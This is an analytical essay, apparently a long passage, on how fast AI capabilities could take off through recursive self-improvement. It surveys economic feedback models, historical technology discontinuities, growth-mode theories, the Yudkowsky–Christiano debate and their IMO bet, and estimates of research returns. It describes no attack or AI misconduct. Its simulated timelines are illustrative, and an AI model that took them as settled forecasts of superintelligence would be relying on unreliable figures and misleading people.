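The self-improvement loop requires only that AI get better at AI research, not at other work such as running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

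Progress would then be fastest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in software, games and much of mathematics. AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles and find new materials through computational chemistry while messier fields barely advanced. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each gain in efficiency reaches them, and whether that share is shrinking. If each 1 percent gain in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent, the total of 1.2 from the example above becomes 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 for broad capabilities. Their progress would then slow down even as algorithms improved at an increasing rate.

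Christiano's test of takeoff speed would miss such a narrow acceleration completely because it relies on world output. The acceleration might not stay narrow, though the theory doesn't give the odds of it spreading. For example, a system pursuing better benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning after release, which would help in almost every field.

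AI will probably also help more with some parts of training a model than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose a training run has two steps that each take half of the computing cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that step's efficiency cuts the total cost by a quarter, and making it ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45 percent. Progress in that step might look explosive for a while, but even if its cost fell to zero, the other half would remain, so overall efficiency could at most double.

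Some components also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip achieves 50 percent of the speed the hardware allows, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI will help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less in designing new architectures, where a proper test may require an expensive training run.

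A spurt may be dangerous even if it ends. If the part that AI couldn't improve made up only a thousandth of the cost, overall efficiency could rise a thousandfold before the spurt stalled, which might be enough for a hard takeoff. The size of that part is what matters for policy, and it could shrink if AI learned to help with the remaining steps.

### Loops through the economy

Companies also earn revenue from more capable AI, and they can create further feedback loops by spending it on chips, data and staff. The revenue can pay for larger training runs, which raise capability even without algorithmic progress, or for experiments and AI researchers to improve the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues note that these loops already operate inside individual companies, although AI has not yet had much effect on the economy as a whole.

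Several loops can together accelerate progress even if none of them could alone. If, in another invented case, the software research loop contributes 0.7, revenue spent on training compute and data contributes 0.2, and revenue spent on experiments and AI researchers contributes 0.15, the sum is 1.05 and progress accelerates. An estimate of the software loop alone could therefore wrongly suggest that AI progress would slow down. The loops through the wider economy take longer, however, because companies must first sell products, raise money and build data centres.

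*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a whole economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software might speed up chip design, and better chips might speed up software research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5 percent of research tasks elsewhere led to a singularity, the point where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

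The six-year figure applies only to the simulation, and the infinity again means that the equations have stopped applying. The more informative result is how little automation the model required outside software. Bottlenecks didn't overturn this result as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough, but whether it would advance that fast remains a hard question.

### Reproduction numbers and the length of a development cycle

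In all these models, a discovery immediately makes the next one easier. In practice, developers first have to test an idea, build it into a new AI model, train that model and put it to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay, and also makes Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction precise.

The central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. It has three parts:

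- the gain in research productivity that a small improvement in AI could bring if nothing got in the way
- the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system
- the rate at which further improvements become harder.

The reproduction number is the gain times the surviving fraction, divided by the rate of hardening. Suppose one more point of capability could raise research productivity by 3 percent, half of that gain survives, and each point makes further progress 1 percent harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 3 / 1 = 1.5. If human reviewers became overwhelmed and only a quarter of the gain survived, it would fall to 0.75. So the feedback loop can weaken even as AI gets better at research.

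A small gain over the existing trend grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the simple case where research is fully automated, the stock of chips is fixed, and capability is measured in doublings of efficiency, the reproduction number is λ/β, the same as *r*.

The delay limits how fast such a gain can grow. However many researchers and chips a company has, a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 1.5, the gain takes at least 1.7 cycles to double. With six-month cycles, a team one point above its trend would need at least about ten months to get two points above it. Three-month cycles would halve that time. The limit applies only to the extra gain, since total capability also rises with the underlying trend and could double sooner.

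A fixed delay also keeps efficiency from becoming infinite in the worked example with *r* at 1.25. The AI researchers working during a cycle come from designs finished before it began, so their number is finite and they can make only finite progress before the next cycle. Efficiency could still grow enormously, because each cycle could produce up to about a quarter more doublings than the last. If better AI kept shortening the cycle, the delay would restrain progress less and less.

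### Why fast progress can mislead

More staff and chips speed up research, but in Burtsev's basic model they don't change the reproduction number, because they bring forward both the useful feedback and the exhaustion of easy improvements in the same proportion. A company that doubled its spending every year could improve its models very rapidly even with a reproduction number of 0.8, but its progress would depend on the spending and would slow down when the spending stopped growing.

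Self-amplifying progress can also look like ordinary progress for a long time. With a reproduction number of 1.05 and a six-month cycle, a gain over the trend would take at least seven years to double. Rapid progress, such as a steep rise in benchmark scores, is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary evidence of self-amplification. A better sign would be each improvement in AI's research ability contributing more to the next one, cycle after cycle.

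Whether the reproduction number has passed 1 may also matter less than it seems. Burtsev simulated five cases in which a research paradigm has a fixed limit and progress gets harder near that limit. He placed AGI halfway to the limit and superintelligence four-fifths of the way, and chose the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from his formula.

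| Strength of feedback in Burtsev's model | Peak reproduction number | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback far too weak to amplify itself still shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence by 19 years. With a strength of 3, the reproduction number is above 1 for a while but falls below 1 before AGI arrives, and the interval still shrinks to about 12 years. Only the strongest feedback produces a hard takeoff, of about five months. Feedback changes the timing much less before AGI than after it, so a forecaster who was roughly right about when AGI would arrive could still be badly wrong about the takeoff.

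Burtsev presents these cases as illustrations and had no direct estimates of the feedback strength or how fast research gets harder. The 72-year baseline results from placing superintelligence close to a fixed limit, where unaided progress is slow by design in the model. A new architecture or theory could raise the limit and start another burst of acceleration.

Burtsev also considers research groups that learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 alone, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's advances. Together they reach 1.1, so their joint progress amplifies itself, although neither company's would alone. Someone auditing either company's internal loop would miss this. In Burtsev's simulations, an open network took 2.8 years to go from AGI to superintelligence, while closed laboratories took 6.1 years, even though the open network put 20 percent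 less effort into research. The settings are again invented, but they point to a trade-off, because the openness that prevents one company from pulling far ahead could also make the takeoff faster for everyone.

### Whether millions of AI researchers could work at once

The Jones law assumes that every doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. This assumption was harmless while the researchers were human. Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, challenges it in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), using the example of a robot factory used to improve its own productivity. No number of present-day engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.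 The Jones law, however, implies that a large enough number of engineers could.

AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. Researchers also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one AI may be particularly prone to such repetition because they have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

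He therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. The ceiling rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If it rises as fast as the AI workforce, the usual result holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

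Small differences in how much the ceiling rises can determine whether growth accelerates. In the earlier example, with *r* at 1.25 and λ at 1, each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. Once the ceiling limits progress, growth accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency raises the ceiling by more than 74 percent. At exactly 74 percent, growth is exponential, and below that it slows. An estimate of *r* from past data couldn't distinguish these cases, because human research teams may never have been large enough to reach the ceiling.

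Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion despite the ceiling, but he considers the usual case for one incomplete, especially as a guide to timing. AI researchers can share code and results instantly and start work with everything their colleagues know, so switching from people to AI might raise the ceiling a great deal at once. They could also become better researchers as well as more numerous ones, and developers might eventually make their thinking more varied than a human team's. His argument still allows one use of past data. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, an explosion on fixed inputs doesn't follow in his model either.

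In these models, Good's claim depends on a few quantities: how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much progress responds to extra effort, how much improvements in AI add to that effort, how long a development cycle lasts, and how many researchers can usefully work at once. Theory can't supply these values or establish that the same equations would hold during a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of staff at leading AI companies has doubled or tripled each year, while automated research could multiply the effective workforce by thousands, far outside the range the equations have had to fit.

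## Historical evidence on sudden jumps in technology and intelligence

Theory doesn't settle how quickly a takeoff would happen, so people often turn to history. They choose earlier changes that seem to resemble a takeoff, which forecasters call a reference class, and use the share that were abrupt as a starting estimate for AI. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, calls this the outside view, as opposed to an inside view based on the details of the case. He cites research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge more accurately when they use both. But AI could belong with inventions, economic revolutions or the evolution of intelligence, and these reference classes give different estimates.

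### Jumps in technology trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, partly by offering a bounty for suggestions. For each invention, they chose a measure, such as how much cotton one person could gin in a day, and gathered historical figures for it.

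In their example of how to measure a jump in years, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. They used personal judgement to decide which jumps were robust.

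Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 of the 38 (32 percent) had a large and robust one. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
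| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
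| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several famous inventions did not cause large jumps. Penicillin caused no sudden change in the trend of American deaths from syphilis, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin caused at most a moderate jump. The researchers also checked two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of image-recognition systems up to AlexNet, a neural network that won a well-known contest in 2012. Neither jumped ahead by as much as ten years of progress at its previous rate.

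Some of the jumps happened when slow progress crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the transatlantic flight this way. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, only slightly faster than ocean liners, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Planes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record jumped to reflect all that extra speed. Someone tracking both speed and range could have predicted the jump.

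AI could have a similar threshold. An AI adds only modestly to the pace of research if a person has to rescue every project it works on. A small improvement that removed this need might speed up research a great deal.

Jumps were also more common in features of a product than in its overall performance. The 16 trends for product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The Paris Gun, for example, fired shells 42 kilometres high but was inaccurate and carried a small payload. By analogy, a sudden rise on one AI benchmark would be weak evidence of a sudden rise in usefulness.

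Changes in the rate of progress may matter more for takeoff than the jumps themselves, since a hard takeoff could follow a smooth curve. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls the link between jumps and rate changes a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and assuming a return to the old rate would be risky.

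### From counts to a base rate

AI Impacts searched for trends that might contain jumps, so its 32 percent is too high to use as a base rate, and its researchers describe it as a loose upper bound. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the 50, and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gives 8 percent, which he rounded up to 10.

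Sempere's sample is fairer, but his measurements are rougher because he mostly relied on a quick reading of each technology's Wikipedia article. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied seven of the technologies in which Sempere saw a plausible big jump and had found jumps in only three. For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to 30 percent but admitted he had no principled method for doing so.

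These percentages cover a technology's whole history, but forecasting takeoff requires the chance of a jump at a particular stage. AI Impacts' data can be used to estimate that chance in two ways, with very different results. Its trends had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies a 1 percent chance in any given decade. But such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress made. The 1 percent figure is relevant to whether AI will jump within the next ten years. The 14 percent figure is relevant to whether AI will pass human level in a jump, whenever that happens, which is closer to the dispute about takeoff.

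Whether a technology counts as a jump can also depend on the metric and the trend it is compared with. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per unit of weight, but showed no clear advance in cost per unit of energy. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph was faster than a ship only for messages of up to about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating, as naval records suggest. Sempere's readers disagreed in a similar way about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. One called it an almost perfect example of continuous progress at predicting text. Another replied that a system can stay on that trend and still jump in reasoning or in writing code, and that any of these abilities might be the one that matters.

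Measuring jumps in years can also hide large ones in fast-moving fields like AI. A ten-year jump is a gain of about 10 percent in a field that improves by 1 percent a year, but about a thousandfold in a field that doubles every year. AI Impacts did not count AlexNet because it was only a few years ahead of its trend. If getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take five years at the existing pace, an AI could do it overnight and still fall below the study's threshold.

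### Hanson's growth modes

Economic history has fewer cases, but they are closer in scale to what people expect of a takeoff. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides two million years of world output into periods, or modes, each with a steady growth rate. Hanson's preferred version uses three modes and fits the data with an average error of 1.7 percent.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Became the largest part of the economy |
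|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. Hanson estimated that if the next growth mode sped up by a similar factor, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks, close to his 2008 projection. He thought the change would probably come within the next century. In his illustration, the economy grew by a larger factor within six years of the first noticeable effects than in the previous two million years. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the change to the new mode to take no more than five years.

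Hanson's numbers depend heavily on the formula. In a simpler version he fitted, where the growth modes just add together, the next doubling time could be anything from two and a half weeks to four years. He also fitted both versions only to data up to 1900. Actual growth over the twentieth century was 37-fold, while the simpler version predicted 35-fold and the one he preferred predicted 22-fold.

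The preferred version has also overestimated growth since then. It implies that output should have doubled about every 13 years in the first two decades of this century, but according to Roodman, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

Two changes of growth mode, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, are a very small sample to generalise from. Hanson added a third by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, though he acknowledged that brain size isn't directly comparable to economic output. The data can barely show whether growth was steady in the hunting era, because only two population estimates cover the period between two million BC and 10,000 BC.

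Roodman explains much the same history without distinct modes. In his model, the growth rate rises smoothly as the economy gets bigger, because more people and wealth produce more ideas. He estimates that each doubling of world output has raised the growth rate by about 46 percent on average. On a suitable graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as gentle waves around a straight line. Extended into the future, the curve reaches infinity at a median date of 2047.

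Roodman suggests that output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world economy might collapse, but he doesn't believe that output will become infinite. A similar forecast from 1960 has already failed. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but its growth has slowed to about 1 percent a year. Growth in output per person in the richest countries has also been roughly constant for two centuries, which Roodman admits is hard to reconcile with his curve.

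Hanson's model predicts a sudden change in growth and Roodman's predicts continuous acceleration, but both allow growth far faster than anything people have experienced. The historical data may be too poor to show which is right. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller conceded that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics might be no more help than informal debate. History gives some reason to doubt that present growth rates are permanent, but it doesn't show whether the next change would take two years or twenty.

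### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the evolution of human intelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of his argument, neuron counts roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. If AI is similar, one more increase in scale, much like the ones before it, could take it from useful to overwhelmingly powerful.

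Humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Animals have been evolving complex brains for about 500 million years, and AI research began around 1955, so the equivalent share of AI's history is about one year. Alexander calls this a very forced comparison, and it can't support a forecast. But it shows why the example of human evolution troubles gradualists, since a chimpanzee-level AI would hardly double the world economy in the years before a human-level one.

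Christiano replied that evolution gradually changes the traits it is selecting for, while other traits can change very fast. It wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, do science or accumulate culture, because these abilities did little for their survival. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities but weren't selected for. Once such changes became useful, progress was quick. He argued that AI companies want useful systems and will make any easy improvement as soon as they find it, so unused improvements shouldn't accumulate in the same way.

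Yudkowsky answered that evolution hadn't selected humans for building nuclear power plants either. Brains that evolved to chip flint axes and outwit rivals turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He granted that progress might look different when developers aim directly at generality, but saw no reason to conclude that a nearly general AI must come first and have nearly as much impact.

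Christiano's reply seems strong for any ability that companies deliberately train and measure. AI research is now one of these abilities, so companies are less likely to have neglected an easy way to improve it than they were in 2021. His reply is weaker for abilities that nobody knows how to measure. If research depends on one of those, such as judging which questions are worth asking, AI could still improve suddenly when developers stumble on a way to train it.

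The human example also looks less sudden when measured by output. In Hanson's data, the output of human and near-human populations doubled every 224,000 years for most of two million years. Faster growth evidently required knowledge accumulated over many generations as well as better brains. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge.

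### How Yudkowsky and Christiano read the same history

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about these precedents at length in late 2021. Christiano thought a soft takeoff more likely but gave a hard one about a one-in-three chance. He preferred to cite the agricultural and industrial revolutions, chess programs, computers, ships and world output. Yudkowsky preferred nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, nobody had built a cryptocurrency with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

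AI Impacts' data don't clearly favour either list of examples. They support Yudkowsky on nuclear weapons and Christiano on chess, where progress was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out. But Christiano also cites ships, and the *Great Eastern* was a sudden jump in ship size. Yudkowsky cites the Wright brothers, but planes produced no jump in any of the speed records until they could cross the Atlantic.

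Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to describe particular AI systems. In a published conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump that AlphaGo represented, and asked whether neural networks had noticeably changed the graph of chess programs over time. In a later conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, an AI that learned to play Atari games. He thought that if the reports about it were true, it came close to refuting Christiano's view, because it was an advance at the frontier of general AI on a problem DeepMind had already seriously tried to solve.

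In another conversation with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger questioned the use of historical base rates. He argued that an algorithm capable of human-level scientific reasoning without vast computing power either exists or doesn't, and that the modest impact of most past inventions doesn't affect which is true. This is a fair objection to treating history as decisive. But nobody yet knows enough about intelligence to settle the matter directly, so for now a base rate is a better starting point than nothing.

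Both men therefore looked for something to bet on. Christiano offered a 25 percent chance that, before 2045, automation would drive four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 percent. But Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before the end of the world. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano recorded the forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, which under the full wording of his forecast is usually problem 6.

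In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Only Google had officially entered, and the contest certified its result, Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Both systems scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth, according to Willison (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Shortly before the contest, Christiano promised in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to concede if an AI built beforehand gave enough fully correct answers within the time limit. On those terms, Yudkowsky appears to have won the bet about gold. Because neither system solved the sixth problem, the results don't count against Christiano's other forecast.

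The bet is weak evidence about who is right on takeoff. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold about twice the probability that Christiano had, so by the rule they discussed, someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's relative weight would have grown by a factor of only about 1.1. But Christiano said that neither of them had thought hard about the question, and that it would be reasonable not to change one's view much.

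Before the 2025 contest, Christiano said progress in mathematics had been near the fastest tenth of the outcomes he had expected. But progress can be faster than forecast without a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The gold medal is therefore consistent with steady improvement crossing a threshold, as happened when planes became able to reach Ireland.

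### A technology that does its own research

None of these precedents includes an invention that took over the work of inventing, and Sempere noted that his base rates might apply only while humans do the research. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with computer chips, whose transistor density human engineers used to double about every eighteen months. Engineers who thought a million times faster would need about 47 seconds if thinking were the only constraint, though other inputs would limit them first. Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so progress should speed up gradually.

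The nearest precedent may be the rise of organised science. Hanson observed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling only about once a century. The whole economy reached a similar pace much later. He took this as weak evidence that a new way of producing and spreading knowledge drove industrial growth. If so, a small part of the economy already growing at the new rate would be an early sign of the next growth mode. This sign would be easy to misread because, as Hanson also pointed out, fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them.

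## Statistical estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers have used past data to try to find out whether *r* is above 1. They choose a measure of research input, such as the number of people working in a field, and a measure of what the research achieved, such as algorithmic efficiency. Then they compare how fast the two have grown. If the number of researchers doubled four times while efficiency doubled six times, *r* is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5.

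This division is reliable only when both quantities grow at steady rates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call it the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* and compare it with statistical models that don't require steady growth. But the choice of what to measure often matters more than the method.

### Ordinary industries

The best-known estimates come from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues compared American research effort with total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014. Research effort, measured as spending on intellectual property divided by the typical earnings of male graduates, grew by 5.15 percent a year.

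The naive method gives an *r* of 0.27, and Bloom's own method gives 0.32. At 0.32, doubling productivity takes almost nine times as much research effort. If AI research had similar returns, automating it on a fixed stock of chips would lead to a rapid slowdown.

Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated *r* at about 0.25, but they doubted that the data could support any precise figure. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that it is hard to tell whether one drove the other. The 66 yearly observations are worth only about three independent ones for separating the effect of extra researchers from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They couldn't rule out that this measure of research effort had no effect on productivity. Someone who is confident for other reasons that it did have an effect can still use the estimate of *r*.

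Productivity is also uncertain, because economists infer it from other statistics. One study found that China's productivity grew by 3.6 percent a year between 1978 and 2004. Another, using different figures for Chinese output, implied growth of about zero.

Deciding which research to count can be just as hard. Bloom and his colleagues considered studying the falling price of light, but gave up because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. AI has the same problem, since language models use ideas from many fields.

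### Chess programs and other software

Chess provides unusually good data, because developers regularly update and rate Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how much less computing power each new version needed to play as well as an older one. They measured research input by the number of tests the developers ran each day. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the naive method gives an *r* of 2.4. Their statistical model gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

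The difference matters because one estimate implies that progress will accelerate and the other that it will slow. At an *r* of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent. In the model, Stockfish improved faster than that because its developers were still using up easy gains, and the naive method treats this temporary pace as permanent.

Unlike the productivity data, the chess data show a statistically significant link between testing and progress. But developers may have run more tests because the work was going well, and Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this.

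In four other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They started with a wide range of possible values for *r*, with 90 percent of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and used the average rate to narrow it. They measured research input by the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median *r* | 90 percent interval |
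|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within limits) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and the data behind it are rough. Erdil and colleagues took a published remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and combined it with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

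The interval for computer vision is consistent with very different takeoff speeds. Suppose AI has automated all research, the stock of chips is fixed, the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, and the growth rate of efficiency rises in proportion to the number of researchers. Efficiency would then grow a thousandfold in 25 months if *r* is 0.8, less than five months if it is 1.4, and about three months if it is 2.4.

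The estimate for computer vision could easily be too low. It implies that the number of authors grew by almost 90 percent a year. That figure is so high partly because Erdil and colleagues counted only papers about both vision and deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, and such a narrow count grows quickly when a field is new. Counting everyone who worked on computer vision would probably show slower growth and therefore a higher *r*.

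Forethought relies mainly on the vision estimate to argue that *r* is probably above 1 for AI software. It also cites how fast efficiency has improved elsewhere. The computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months. For the board game Go, it halved every four months. AI software has improved unusually fast compared with other algorithms. In a broader survey, almost half of the algorithm families had barely become more efficient over several decades.

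Forethought also argues that efficiency figures leave out much of what software research achieves. For example, developers turned a model that only continued text into a useful assistant, which made it far more valuable without reducing the compute needed to run it. Counting such gains would raise *r*. However, the vision estimate concerns the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers that can run on a given stock of chips depends on the compute needed to run each one. These two amounts may not fall at the same rate.

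An *r* below 1 wouldn't rule out a very fast start. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

### Inputs at a leading AI company

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the paper-counting method to language models. Their central estimate was higher than those for vision and reinforcement learning, and the whole 90 percent interval was above 1. But they considered paper counts a poor measure of research input, because much AI research consists of training models, which the counts don't directly capture.

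They therefore made a second estimate from data on OpenAI's staff and computing power after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The inputs are continuous growth rates, so a rate of 1.1 means roughly tripling each year.

| Quantity | Growth rate | Multiplies each year by about |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency of language models | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |

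To combine compute and staff into one measure, Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its share of research spending. If a company spends its money well, the last dollar spent on chips should help as much as the last dollar spent on salaries, so the shares indicate how much each input contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute's share 59 percent. A more detailed calculation puts it at 75 percent, and they used the average, 67 percent. This gives

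growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

*r* = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

On these figures, efficiency has grown almost exactly as fast as research input. But most of the growth in input came from compute, which would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion.

Ho and Whitfill considered a simple case in which research input is compute^0.67 × labour^0.33, a form economists call Cobb–Douglas. If the number of AI researchers doubles while experimental compute stays fixed, research input rises by only about 26 percent. Progress then accelerates only if 0.33 × *r* exceeds 1, which requires an *r* above 3. With *r* at 0.96, the product is about 0.32. Multiplying by 0.33 brings all of their estimates below 1, including the high one from papers on language models.

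Compute's exact share of spending makes little difference to *r*, which is 0.99 if the share is 59 percent and 0.93 if it is 75 percent. The share matters more when compute is fixed, because the final figure then falls from 0.40 to 0.23. Both results imply a slowdown if the Cobb–Douglas form is right. The spending data alone can't show that it is, because other formulas would fit the same shares but give different results once AI labour became abundant.

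### How much one point of capability must add

Cunningham and colleagues used similar data to calculate their 15 percent threshold. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute each triple every year. Research input therefore grows as fast as efficiency, which makes *r* equal to 1.

They also needed to know how much a gain in efficiency adds to capability. Across existing models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. In their units, this is an elasticity of 6.5, and acceleration sustains itself if

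1 × 6.5 × (proportional gain in research effort per ECI point) > 1

The gain must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and if each point raises research effort by 15 percent, 4.5 points roughly double it. When *r* is 1, that is just enough to keep each doubling from taking longer than the last.

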